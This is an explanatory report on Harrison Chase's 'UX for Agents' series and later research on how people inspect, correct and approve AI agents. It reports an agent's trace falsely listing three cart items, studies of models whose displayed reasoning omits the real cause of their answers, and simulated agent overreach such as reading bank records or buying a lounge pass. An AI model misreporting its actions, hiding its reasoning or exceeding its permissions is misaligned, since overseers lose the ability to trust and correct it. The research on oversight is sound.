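# Harrison Chase's "UX for Agents" series: how interfaces let people inspect, correct and trust AI agents

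## The three posts and what they argue

"UX for Agents" is a series of three short posts about how people should work with AI agents. Harrison Chase, co-founder and chief executive of the software company LangChain, published them on the company's blog in July and August 2024. UX stands for user experience, meaning what a person sees of a program and can do with it. Chase bases his design arguments on products he has seen and an email assistant he was building for himself, and he reports no data on users.

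Chase released the first LangChain code as a free package in October 2022, he recalls in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025). He and Ankush Gola founded the company in early 2023, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026). The company still gives away its two programming frameworks, LangChain and LangGraph, and sells LangSmith, a platform on which customers run agents, test them and look up what the agents did. The company says that more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, and it raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion in November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*.

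An agent, in Chase's simplest description, is a language model running in a loop. A program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result, repeating this until the model decides the task is done. In an example from MoveTheNeedle.news, a customer disputes a delivery. The model requests the order record, then the carrier's tracking data, then the shop's refund policy, and the program fetches each in turn. The model then proposes a refund. Each request is a tool call, a structured instruction to run an outside function. In a 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, Chase said that a system is an agent to the extent that the model decides the order of the steps. An ordinary program would make the same three look-ups for every complaint, but an agent may skip or repeat one, so nobody knows beforehand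 exactly what it will do.

### From a conference talk to the posts

The series goes back to a talk, *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, that Chase gave in March 2024 at AI Ascent, a conference run by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had just invested in LangChain. He said that planning, user experience and memory needed work before agents could do real jobs. Models at the time could not reliably plan a long series of steps, so developers wrote much of the plan into their programs. Agents also needed to remember corrections and facts about their users. Chase thought that nobody had yet found the right way for people to interact with agents, but he admired how Devin, a coding agent released a week or two earlier, let users go back to an earlier point in the work, change something and have the agent continue from there.

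Chase told Pat Grady on Sequoia Capital's podcast that interfaces matter so much because language models still make mistakes. Sonya Huang, his other interviewer, described as great progress a research agent that could resolve only 12.5% of a set of real software issues. Chase then listed most of what the posts would propose: a visible record of the agent's steps, the ability to rewind, an inbox for agents' questions, and a document that a person and an agent edit at the same time.

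*UX for Agents, Part 1* (2024), dated 26 July, covers chat and compares agents that stream their work to the screen with agents that reply only when finished. *UX for Agents, Part 2* (2024), dated 2 August, covers agents that work in the background, which Chase calls "ambient". *UX for Agents, Part 3* (2024), dated 10 August, briefly covers spreadsheets, generated interfaces and shared documents. Chase thanks Nuno Campos, LangChain's founding engineer, for many of the original thoughts and analogies, and in Part 3 he credits Campos with the distinction between background and collaborative work.

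### The argument, put together

Chase doesn't state a single thesis for the series, so the one below is pieced together from the posts, with help from the talk and the podcast.

Chase starts the series with three ways agents differ from older software: latency, unreliability and natural-language interfaces. An agent can take minutes, can go wrong at any step, and acts on a sentence that may have more than one meaning, whereas a calculator answers at once, gives the same answer every time and accepts only valid input.

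People therefore need to see what an agent has done and correct its mistakes. In Part 2, Chase imagines an agent that makes a wrong choice at step 4 of 10. A user who can see the record of steps can go back to step 4, rather than having to notice from the final answer alone that something went wrong and then guess where.

Interfaces differ in how much they let users see and correct an agent's work. Chat lets the user correct the model by replying, and a chat window that shows the steps as they happen also lets the user follow along. A chat window that shows only the finished reply leaves the user, in Chase's phrase, "in the dark". A background agent's steps are hidden unless the designer provides a place to view them.

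So the interface affects how much work a person can hand over. Chase writes that letting an agent run unwatched takes some trust, and he proposes to build it by showing the agent's steps and letting people correct them. A person can then have many background agents working at once, whereas chat mostly limits them to one task at a time.

Chase weakens the claim that people need to see everything. In Part 1, he sympathetically discusses Linus Lee, a designer of AI tools who deliberately made an interface opaque so that users would delegate to it and stop supervising. A larger problem is that showing people the steps may not earn their trust. The argument depends on people opening the record, reading it and recognising the bad step, and the posts don't test whether they do. The premise that agents are unreliable is also weaker than it was. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Context Engineering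 Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase discusses agents that work alone for long periods, which the weak planners of 2024 could rarely do. That makes delegation more attractive, but longer runs also leave more steps to check.

The posts all deal with a tension that Chase described in the March talk. Agents make mistakes, so they still need a person, but if that person is in the loop too much, the agent does little that is useful. An agent that asks permission before every email, for example, saves its owner little work. In the podcast he called the problem "paradoxical", because more independence makes an agent more useful but also gives it more room to go wrong. Part 2 proposes moving the person from "in the loop", where the agent stops and waits for them, to "on the loop", where they can watch, pause and rewind an agent that otherwise keeps going.

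LangChain sells tools for this, and Chase is open about the connection. At the end of Part 3, he explains that the company, though not known for interface design, spends so much time on it because the way people interact with agents determines what infrastructure LangChain has to build. He says that interface trends directly influenced LangGraph Cloud, a service for running agents (renamed LangSmith Deployment in October 2025). His examples are its streaming modes, its background runs and its handling of "double-texting", when a user sends a second message before the agent has dealt with the first. LangChain's *Announcing LangGraph v0.1 & LangGraph Cloud* (2024) is dated 27 June, a month before Part 1, and the service was then in closed beta. The announcement also described pauses for human approval, editing of an agent's actions before they run, and "time travel" to earlier states. The posts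 therefore recommend features that the company had just put on the market, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Confidence in AI Results

The most explicit version of the argument came a year later, from Elovic and Chase (2025), in *The Hidden Metric That Determines AI Product Success*. Assaf Elovic was then head of AI at Monday.com, which makes work-management software. The article claims that the success of an AI product has almost nothing to do with the accuracy of its model, and a great deal to do with "Confidence in AI Results", or CAIR:

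CAIR = Value ÷ (Risk × Correction)

Value is the benefit when the AI succeeds, risk is the consequence of an error, and correction is the effort of fixing one. The main example is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI. Its suggestions stay on the programmer's own machine, where a mistake harms nobody and the programmer can delete it. Elovic and Chase then imagine a Cursor that sends its code straight to the live system. The risk would be high, but they think confidence would remain reasonably high if the programmer could easily roll the change back. Without rollback, confidence would collapse, even though the model is the same.

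The table lists their ratings for these designs and two others. The last column, added for this report, shows the formula's result when low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Design | Value | Risk | Correction | CAIR, according to Elovic and Chase | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor as sold | High | Low | Low | Very high | 3 |
| Cursor writing to live systems, easy rollback | High | High | Low to medium | Reasonably high | 0.5 to 1 |
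| Cursor writing to live systems, no rollback | High | High | High | Low | 0.33 |
| Monday.com's AI Blocks, which change live work boards | High | Medium | Medium | Moderate | 0.75 |
| Tax software that files returns by itself | High | High | High | Very low | 0.33 |

From such cases the article derives five design principles:

1. Put human approval at the key decision points, such as before an irreversible action, and leave it out elsewhere.
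2. Make actions easy to undo.
3. Isolate consequences with previews, drafts and sandboxes, so that trying something and deploying it are separate acts.
4. Explain why the AI decided as it did, so that a user can fix one bad assumption and keep the rest.
5. Let users begin with low-risk features and take on more powerful ones as their confidence grows.

CAIR is a sensible checklist that turns the loose advice of 2024 into questions a product team can ask about a particular button, but it is much weaker as a formula. It requires dividing ratings such as "high" and "medium", and the article never specifies how much larger one is than the other. The article gives Cursor without rollback and the tax software the same three ratings, yet scores the first "low" and the second "very low". With the numbers above, Cursor with rollback scores above or below Monday.com's product depending on whether correction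 counts as low or medium, yet the article ranks Cursor higher. Elovic and Chase write that CAIR can be "measured, predicted, and optimized for", but they give no procedure for measuring it.

Then there is the chance that the AI is right, which the formula leaves out. Elovic and Chase say it is already part of value, because a failed attempt is worth nothing to the user. Chase had treated it differently in a slightly earlier talk, *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*, which borrowed from his conversations with Elovic. There he multiplied the probability of success by the value of success, subtracted the corresponding term for errors, and required the result to exceed the cost of running the agent. With *p* for the probability of success, that is:

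*p* × value − (1 − *p*) × cost of an error > running cost

The two versions can give very different results when errors are serious. If a success adds 10 and an error subtracts 50, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% lifts the left-hand side of the talk's formula from 1 to 7. If accuracy enters CAIR only through value, the same improvement raises CAIR by about 12%. When an error subtracts only 1, the two versions nearly agree, because the talk's formula also rises by about 13%. This matters for the article's boldest claim, that an 85% accurate AI in a high-CAIR design will consistently beat a 95% accurate one in a low-CAIR design on adoption and satisfaction, because most of that result is built into the CAIR formula.

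The evidence that these features increase adoption is also thin. Elovic and Chase say that prominent undo features have consistently doubled adoption and that adoption is three to four times higher with sandboxes. They name no product, number of users or comparison group for either figure, so both are reports of experience from two practitioners.

One premise is out of date. The article, published in June 2025, says language models are "fundamentally unreliable" at calculation and therefore ranks tax, accounting and investment among the hardest fields for AI products. There was little evidence on tax even then. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), published a month later, reported no earlier formal test of whether models could calculate taxes. By 2026, numbers and calculations had become the easiest category of tax work in Vals AI's *tax agent bench*, with a best score of 87.97%, while forms and filings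 were harder, at 73.18%. There is still reason to keep a person involved in a tax return, but arithmetic is no longer the main one. Columbia University's DAPLab, which tests whether an agent notices missing facts and asks the taxpayer for them, still finds complete tax filing a challenge for the nine models it evaluated.

The most serious problem with CAIR is that it is meant to measure willingness to use a product, and people can be willing to use a product they shouldn't. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes how much people trust automation from how much trust it deserves. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Relying on the agent is a behaviour, which trust influences but doesn't fully determine. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what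 the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in after the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of it, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Some of the CAIR principles are reasonable by this standard. If users can undo a mistake with one keystroke, it makes sense for them to use a tool that is often wrong, and they don't have to believe any given suggestion. Other ways of raising confidence change how risky the AI seems. In his enterprise talk, Chase tells of a customer who showed a company's review panel the record of an agent's steps in LangSmith. The meeting ended early, and the panel saw less risk in the agent than before. That is a good outcome only if the agent was safer than the panel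 had feared, and the story doesn't show whether it was. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual way to find out, which is to change how trustworthy the system is and measure whether people's reliance changes with it. Elovic and Chase instead advise product teams to make one design change and measure adoption before and after. A rise in adoption wouldn't show whether users had become better judges of the AI or merely less afraid of it.

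## Chat: watching an agent work or waiting for its answer

The same agent can use streaming or non-streaming chat, which differ in what the user sees before the answer is ready. In streaming chat, the reply appears as the model writes it, along with the agent's tool calls and their results. Chase gives ChatGPT as the example. In non-streaming chat, the user sends a message and sees nothing until the finished reply arrives, as when texting a friend.

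### Streaming chat

Chase argues that a chat window puts little or nothing between the user and the model, because people program language models mainly in natural language. He compares it to the terminal of early computers, where people typed commands to the operating system. Windows and icons came later and were easier for most purposes, but the terminal gave more direct access. Chase suggests that chat might likewise be only the first interface to language models.

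Streaming also makes the wait useful. An agent that spends several minutes comparing flights can show which sites it has searched and what it found. Chase writes that this lets the user understand "exactly what is happening under the hood". If the agent has searched the wrong dates, the user can correct it by replying, as in any other chat.

Chase concedes that messaging services such as iMessage and Slack had no streaming in 2024, that sitting and watching a long task is awkward, and that a person generally has to start each exchange. Slack has since added streaming. In October 2025, *New features designed for Slack apps sending AI responses* (Slack, 2025) announced functions that let an app open a reply, add text to it as the model produces it, and close it. Watching a task has become more awkward because agents now work for much longer.

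Chat has spread further than the terminal comparison would suggest. *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck*, a blog post by a heavy user of agents, lists several business products that have adopted ChatGPT's layout, with the conversation in the middle and old conversations at the side. According to the post, chat is easy to start with but leaves a wall of text that makes it hard to tell at the end of a week what the agents got done.

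### Non-streaming chat

People already text each other, so Chase expects them to adapt easily to texting an agent. They also don't expect a friend to reply immediately, so a slow, complicated agent has time to work. Since there is nothing to watch, the user can do something else. Chase wonders whether ordinary messaging will replace streaming, which looks more futuristic, as people come to trust agents more.

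A silent wait can affect trust by itself. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) tested a conversational agent that paused to suit the conversation, and participants took its silences as a sign of thought and care. The pauses raised affective (emotional) trust in one of two scenarios, but didn't raise trust in the agent's competence and accuracy in either. The study used personal conversations, not delegated tasks. Still, one participant found the slower advice more convincing, even though slowness is a poor reason to believe advice.

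Waiting also leaves room for double-texting. Suppose a user asks an agent to email five colleagues that a meeting is on Tuesday. After three emails have gone out, the user adds, "Make it Wednesday." LangChain's *double texting*, a page of product documentation, gives developers four ways to handle this:

| Setting | What happens to the second message | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Enqueue | It waits until the first task is finished | All five colleagues read "Tuesday" before the agent starts on the correction |
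| Reject | The system refuses it | All five read "Tuesday", and the user has to ask again |
| Interrupt | The agent stops, keeps its progress and takes in the new message | Three have read "Tuesday", and the agent can see whom to correct |
| Rollback | The system erases the first request and all progress on it, then starts afresh | Three have read "Tuesday", and the agent receives "Make it Wednesday" without the request it amends |

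LangChain makes enqueue the default. Interrupting looks best here, but it can stop the agent halfway through a tool call, leaving the developer to clean up. Rollback restores the agent's saved state but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

Chase says that streaming chat generally avoids the problem because the user can't type while the agent is streaming. But that weakens his case for streaming. A user who sees the agent search the wrong dates would like to correct it immediately, but with the text box blocked, they have to wait or stop the run.

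### Linus Lee's opaque agent

Chase takes his example of delegation from Linus Lee's short post *Complete delegation* (17 May 2024). Lee built an agent that kept records in a database for him, and he talked to it through iMessage. The agent acted without asking for approval, and Lee saw only the text it sent him, not its tool calls or the data it stored. The one safeguard was that all actions were append-only, so the agent could add records but not overwrite or delete them. Lee wrote that this ruled out data loss, though not "massive data chaos".

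At first it felt weird, and he opened the database after each exchange to check that the agent had updated the right records. After a few hours he stopped checking. He attributes his trust to the agent's high success rate, having seen that it "doesn't let me down, over and over again". He gave up control over how the agent did things and cared only whether it gave him good answers later.

Lee came to trust the agent without seeing any of its steps, which challenges the idea that people need to see them. But he did inspect its work, because he could look in the database and compare the agent's answers with what it had stored. His experience suggests that checking results can replace watching steps when the results are easy to check and mistakes are easy to repair (low "correction" in the CAIR formula). A database entry takes seconds to check, but a market report assembled from forty websites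 takes longer, and an append-only rule doesn't help when an agent emails the wrong person.

A few hours of checking also can't establish a low error rate. Lee doesn't say how many checks he made, but even if he made 50 and found no mistakes, an agent that fails 6% of the time would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At ten requests a day, that agent would make about four errors a week. Once he stopped checking, Lee would notice an error only when a later answer was visibly wrong, so if the agent failed to save a record, he would assume it had been saved until he needed it. He was also the only user, he had built the system himself, and he didn't vary its reliability to see whether his trust changed with it.

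In a user study of a tool for planning the work of several agents, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that users trusted the AI-assisted features more and checked less as they gained experience. Early in a session they examined intermediate results carefully, but later they accepted outputs that looked plausible, which the paper attributes to fatigue. Lee also came to check less, but he attributes the change to success. Checking less looks the same in both cases, but it is sensible only if the agent has proved reliable.

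### What people miss when they can see the steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing Chase's claim about streaming. The researchers studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a live view of the browser. An agent's trace is the record of its steps and stated reasons. The team ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with such agents.

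Participants in the first study had the agent do three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In the runs that finished without a technical fault or timeout, person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium sums wrong.

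The aquarium errors were small and easy to miss. Six times the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the trace was wrong. It listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two.

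Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and because the agent was slow, most wanted to leave it running and come back. The second study therefore gave 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, finished runs with three kinds of summary. The flowchart showed the agent's actions as linked boxes. The citation summary was a short written justification with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

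| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent had approached the task much as they would have. That explains why the flowchart did worst, since a step in a sensible plan can be carried out badly, and a flowchart shows only the plan. However, each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how difficult those tasks were.

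In the final study, 12 new participants each judged four finished runs with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The new interface kept the trace and added a checklist of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers wrote these additions by hand and followed the trace even where it was false, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

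The study measures the differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a slight correction for small samples. For example, when participants missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by a standard deviation of about 1.34 and applying the correction gives 0.85. By the study's cut-offs, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

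| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

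The gain in accuracy was two judgements, 37 correct out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants rejected two fewer right answers, and that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

The confidence scores are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), so low confidence was some indication of an error. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident (4.82 against 4.71).

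The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because the samples are small. Four of the five intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect or an opposite one, and the fifth barely excludes zero. The comparison of missed errors is based on 22 judgements by at most 12 people. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the differences in accuracy. No one in the second or third study watched an agent live. The three studies do show that experienced users with the full trace can miss errors that matter, so seeing the steps doesn't guarantee understanding "exactly" what is happening.

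### How much people read

Outside a laboratory, people may not read the trace at all. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 67.0% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or path through the task, and 73.9% said they review its changes by hand. But 42.1% of those who answered the later questions sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 31.8% watch less closely once an agent has been reliable. One interviewee said that following the reasoning too closely turns a person from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer". Another had seen the reasoning disappear when the final answer appeared.

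These are people's own accounts, and volunteers for a study of agent permissions may be more careful than most. Boris Cherny is on the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, which can see how people actually use it. In a forum comment posted as bcherny, he explained that a 2026 change hides the model's thinking from the screen "since most people don't look at it". Hiding the thinking also makes the program faster, and users can turn the display back on.

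Streaming may still be useful to them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, which is hard to do without seeing any of the work, and 57.9% want permanent logs. People seem to want a record they can consult when the stakes are high.

### Whether the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

Even a careful reader depends on the trace being accurate, and part of the trace is the model's own explanation of its actions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls such reasoning faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Researchers often test this by putting a misleading hint in a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the user reads a plausible derivation that leaves out the real cause. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*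 (2026) summarises earlier work in which models frequently did this. It also cites two studies from 2025 that found reasoning mostly faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between easy and hard questions. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning, and used another model to judge, from the text alone, whether the first had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions that mostly need recall, the classifier could often predict the answer almost from the start, while the text still read as if the model were working it out. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity advanced almost in step. The gap between their rates of progress, which is zero when they keep pace, was 0.417 on the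 easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the gap on the harder questions was still 0.227. Models backtracked or changed course in the text almost only in answers where their internal confidence also shifted a lot, so these moments are probably worth a reader's attention. These results all come from multiple-choice questions and may not hold for long agent tasks.

Some parts of a trace are therefore more reliable than others. The program that carries out a tool call can log it directly, so the entry for a flight search can be accurate whatever the model's reason for searching. The model's stated reasons and its reports of what it did come only from the model. In the pizza order, data read directly from the restaurant's cart would have shown two items. Users of commercial products often see even less of the reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries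 instead of the original, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

The same paper measured how displayed reasoning affects people's judgement. High-school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems were right. Half were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the full reasoning accepted 75.0% of the right ones and 54.0% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures are slightly more favourable than that, since overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, but the reasoning did not help people spot errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust in deliberately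 flawed reasoning mainly followed whether they agreed with the verdict.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one group saw arguments for and against the model's answer. Another model wrote these arguments afterwards, and they were not meant to show how the first model had reached its answer. This group accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, the lowest rate for wrong answers in any group. It accepted about seven fewer wrong answers per hundred than the group given no explanation, a small difference for groups of 25.

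## Background agents: correcting their steps and answering their requests

A chat user either watches the response stream in or waits for it to arrive. In Part 2, Chase argues that agents will reach their potential only when they can work in the background. His first reason is that people accept longer delays when they aren't sitting at a chat window, so an agent can do more work more carefully. His second is that one person can have many agents running at once.

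*Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) narrowed the term to agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly". An event stream is a continuous feed of events, such as arriving emails. By the 2024 usage, an agent that compares flights while its user is in a meeting is a background agent. By the 2025 definition, something other than a user's message must also be able to start it. For example, an incoming email might prompt the agent to draft a reply before its owner has seen the email. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital talk, *Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox*, Chase spoke of thousands of such agents at work and said they run without the user knowing. That makes them harder to oversee than a chat agent, because a person who didn't start a task may not know there is anything to check.

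### In the loop and on the loop

Part 2 proposes moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". For example, when a clerk is in the loop, an agent must wait for the clerk's approval before paying each refund, which achieves nothing if the clerk approves them all without reading them. If the clerk is on the loop instead, the agent pays refunds immediately, and the clerk catches a wrong one only by looking for it.

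Chase didn't keep to these terms. His January 2025 post uses "human-in-the-loop" for every way a background agent and a person interact, including notifications that don't stop the agent. His 2025 talk also applies the term to rewinding, which Part 2 had called "human-on-the-loop." Using one term for both approval and rewinding obscures a practical difference, since approval comes before an action and rewinding comes after it.

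### Three ways to correct step 4

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a conference in California, and the invitation gives the location only as "San José". The agent reads the invitation, notes the dates and checks the user's calendar (steps 1 to 3). At step 4 it searches for flights to SJO, the airport of San José in Costa Rica, instead of SJC, the airport in San José, California. It then picks a flight, finds a hotel, adds up the cost and blocks out the days in the calendar (steps 5 to 8). It emails the arrival time to the organiser (step 9) and reports to the user (step 10).

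Most of the later steps depend on the wrong airport, so the user opens the trace and goes back to step 4. Part 2 offers three ways to correct it:

| Correction | What the user does | What the model receives when the run resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Write the right call | Replaces SJO with SJC in the tool call | A record in which the agent chose SJC in the first place |
| Tell the agent what to change | Writes "Use SJC, not SJO" | The call with SJO, followed by the user's remark |
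| Change the instructions or state, then rerun | Changes "San José" to "San José, California" | The clearer task and steps 1 to 3, with no sign of SJO |

Chase says that the agent is aware of its mistake in the second case and unaware of it in the third. A model doesn't remember earlier steps, so the program sends it a record of the run before each new one. The model can take account of a mistake only if the record contains it. The bad call is still in the record in the second case, but in the third the program restores the record from before step 4, when the agent hadn't yet made the call.

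Each correction suits a different fault. Writing the call is exact, but the user has to know the airport code and the format the tool expects. Giving an instruction takes only plain language, but the model can still get the new call wrong. Changing the task removes the cause if the task was ambiguous, but if the model just made a mistake, the new record contains nothing to keep it from making the same mistake again.

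People may prefer to write an agent's action themselves rather than give the agent feedback. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by card. Half of them could intervene as the agent carried out its plan. They specified an action themselves 445 times, and gave feedback 91 times before an action and 163 times after one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those of 2026, so people may now be more willing to give feedback and let the agent rewrite the action.

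All three corrections need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state at one step. LangGraph saves one between actions. According to LangChain's documentation, a run that resumes from a checkpoint keeps the saved results of the earlier steps and runs the later ones again. LangChain explains that the resumed run becomes a new branch in the history, so the user can still look up the original. An older LangChain guide demonstrates the first correction with code that changes the search query in a saved tool call to one about the weather in San Francisco. In Part 2, Chase again used Devin as his example of a product that already worked this way.

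### Emails can't be unsent

Rewinding to step 4 restores the agent's record, but the organiser still has the email from step 9. The later steps then run again, so the organiser gets a second email with a different arrival time. The restored record doesn't include the first email, so the agent has no reason to apologise for it or explain the change.

Chase doesn't discuss this in Part 2, but his January 2025 post suggests holding "dangerous" actions for approval. The travel agent would do steps 1 to 8 by itself and stop before sending the email. The user would be in the loop only for work they can't undo, and on the loop for the rest. Elovic and Chase's CAIR article recommends the same division.

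How often such an agent stops depends on its job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the run, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. An email assistant would have to stop much more often, because its job is to send email, which is hard to undo.

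### From Slack to an inbox, and back to chat

In 2024, Chase's own email assistant could answer simple messages but needed his help with complicated bug reports and decisions such as whether to attend a conference. It sent him questions in Slack, he replied with his opinion in a thread, and it then wrote the email. For wider use, he imagined something like a customer support dashboard listing the requests by priority. He had called it an "Agent Inbox", then observed that it was really an inbox for people to help agents, which he found "a bit of a chilling thought".

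By January 2025 LangChain had built one. Chase explains that Slack notifications piled up if he missed a few, and that Slack was awkward for anything except messages. A separate page could show every open request and have its own buttons and forms. The post describes three kinds of request:

- **Notify:** the agent points out something it can't act on, such as a document waiting for Chase's signature.
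- **Question:** the agent lacks a fact or preference and asks for it, as with the conference.
- **Review:** the agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, and the user approves it, edits it or says what to change.

Review lets the user make the first two of Part 2's corrections before the agent acts, when they can still prevent harm. Chase also expects these exchanges to build trust because they resemble how colleagues talk to each other. But an unreliable agent can ask questions as politely as a reliable one, so this resemblance could build trust whether or not the agent deserves it.

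In the January 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Chase described a change to the inbox. The first version had no live conversation, so after answering a request from the agent, he had to wait for the next one. This was frustrating when he only wanted to make very small changes to an important email. Opening the inbox now brings the user into a chat with the agent, which he called "a big unlock". He said of an inbox without live conversation, "I don't think that really works right now", though it might if agents come to need less correction. In 2024 he had presented background work as a way past the limits of chat, but by 2026 he wanted people to switch between the two.

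LangSmith Fleet, LangChain's product for building agents without code, now works this way. According to LangChain's documentation, users set each tool to "Auto", which lets it run freely, or "Ask", which makes the agent pause so they can accept the action, or reject it and say what to change. LangChain's product page, *Agents for the whole company*, also mentions editing actions. The inbox lists an agent's threads, and each opens as a conversation.

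LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* (2026) describes one inbox for all of a company's agents and sets out who can approve what. If an agent uses the same login for everyone, only people who can edit the agent can review its actions. If it uses each user's own login, each user sees only their own requests.

Slack has also returned. According to LangChain's *LangSmith Fleet changelog*, since June 2026 a paused agent has posted a notice in the thread where the task began, with a link to the agent's chat. *New in LangSmith Fleet* (Broekhuizen, 2026) explains that by July users could answer questions and approve actions in the Slack thread. The trace takes more effort to reach. Users open it from the diagnostics under "Advanced settings", or by right-clicking a thread in the inbox. This meets the standard in Part 2, which is only that people can click through to the steps, but few users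 are likely to find the trace by chance.

### Whether approval stops unwanted actions

Chase writes that when a person must approve an agent's emails, "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". That is true only if the person reads each email and notices any errors. People often miss errors even when given a full trace, and a request for approval usually shows much less.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three kinds of permission on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were "overreach", such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

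One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
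|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than review by a model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

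Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let only 15 through. Participants decided the other 199 themselves and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't know in advance what the agent would try, chose "ask" there too.

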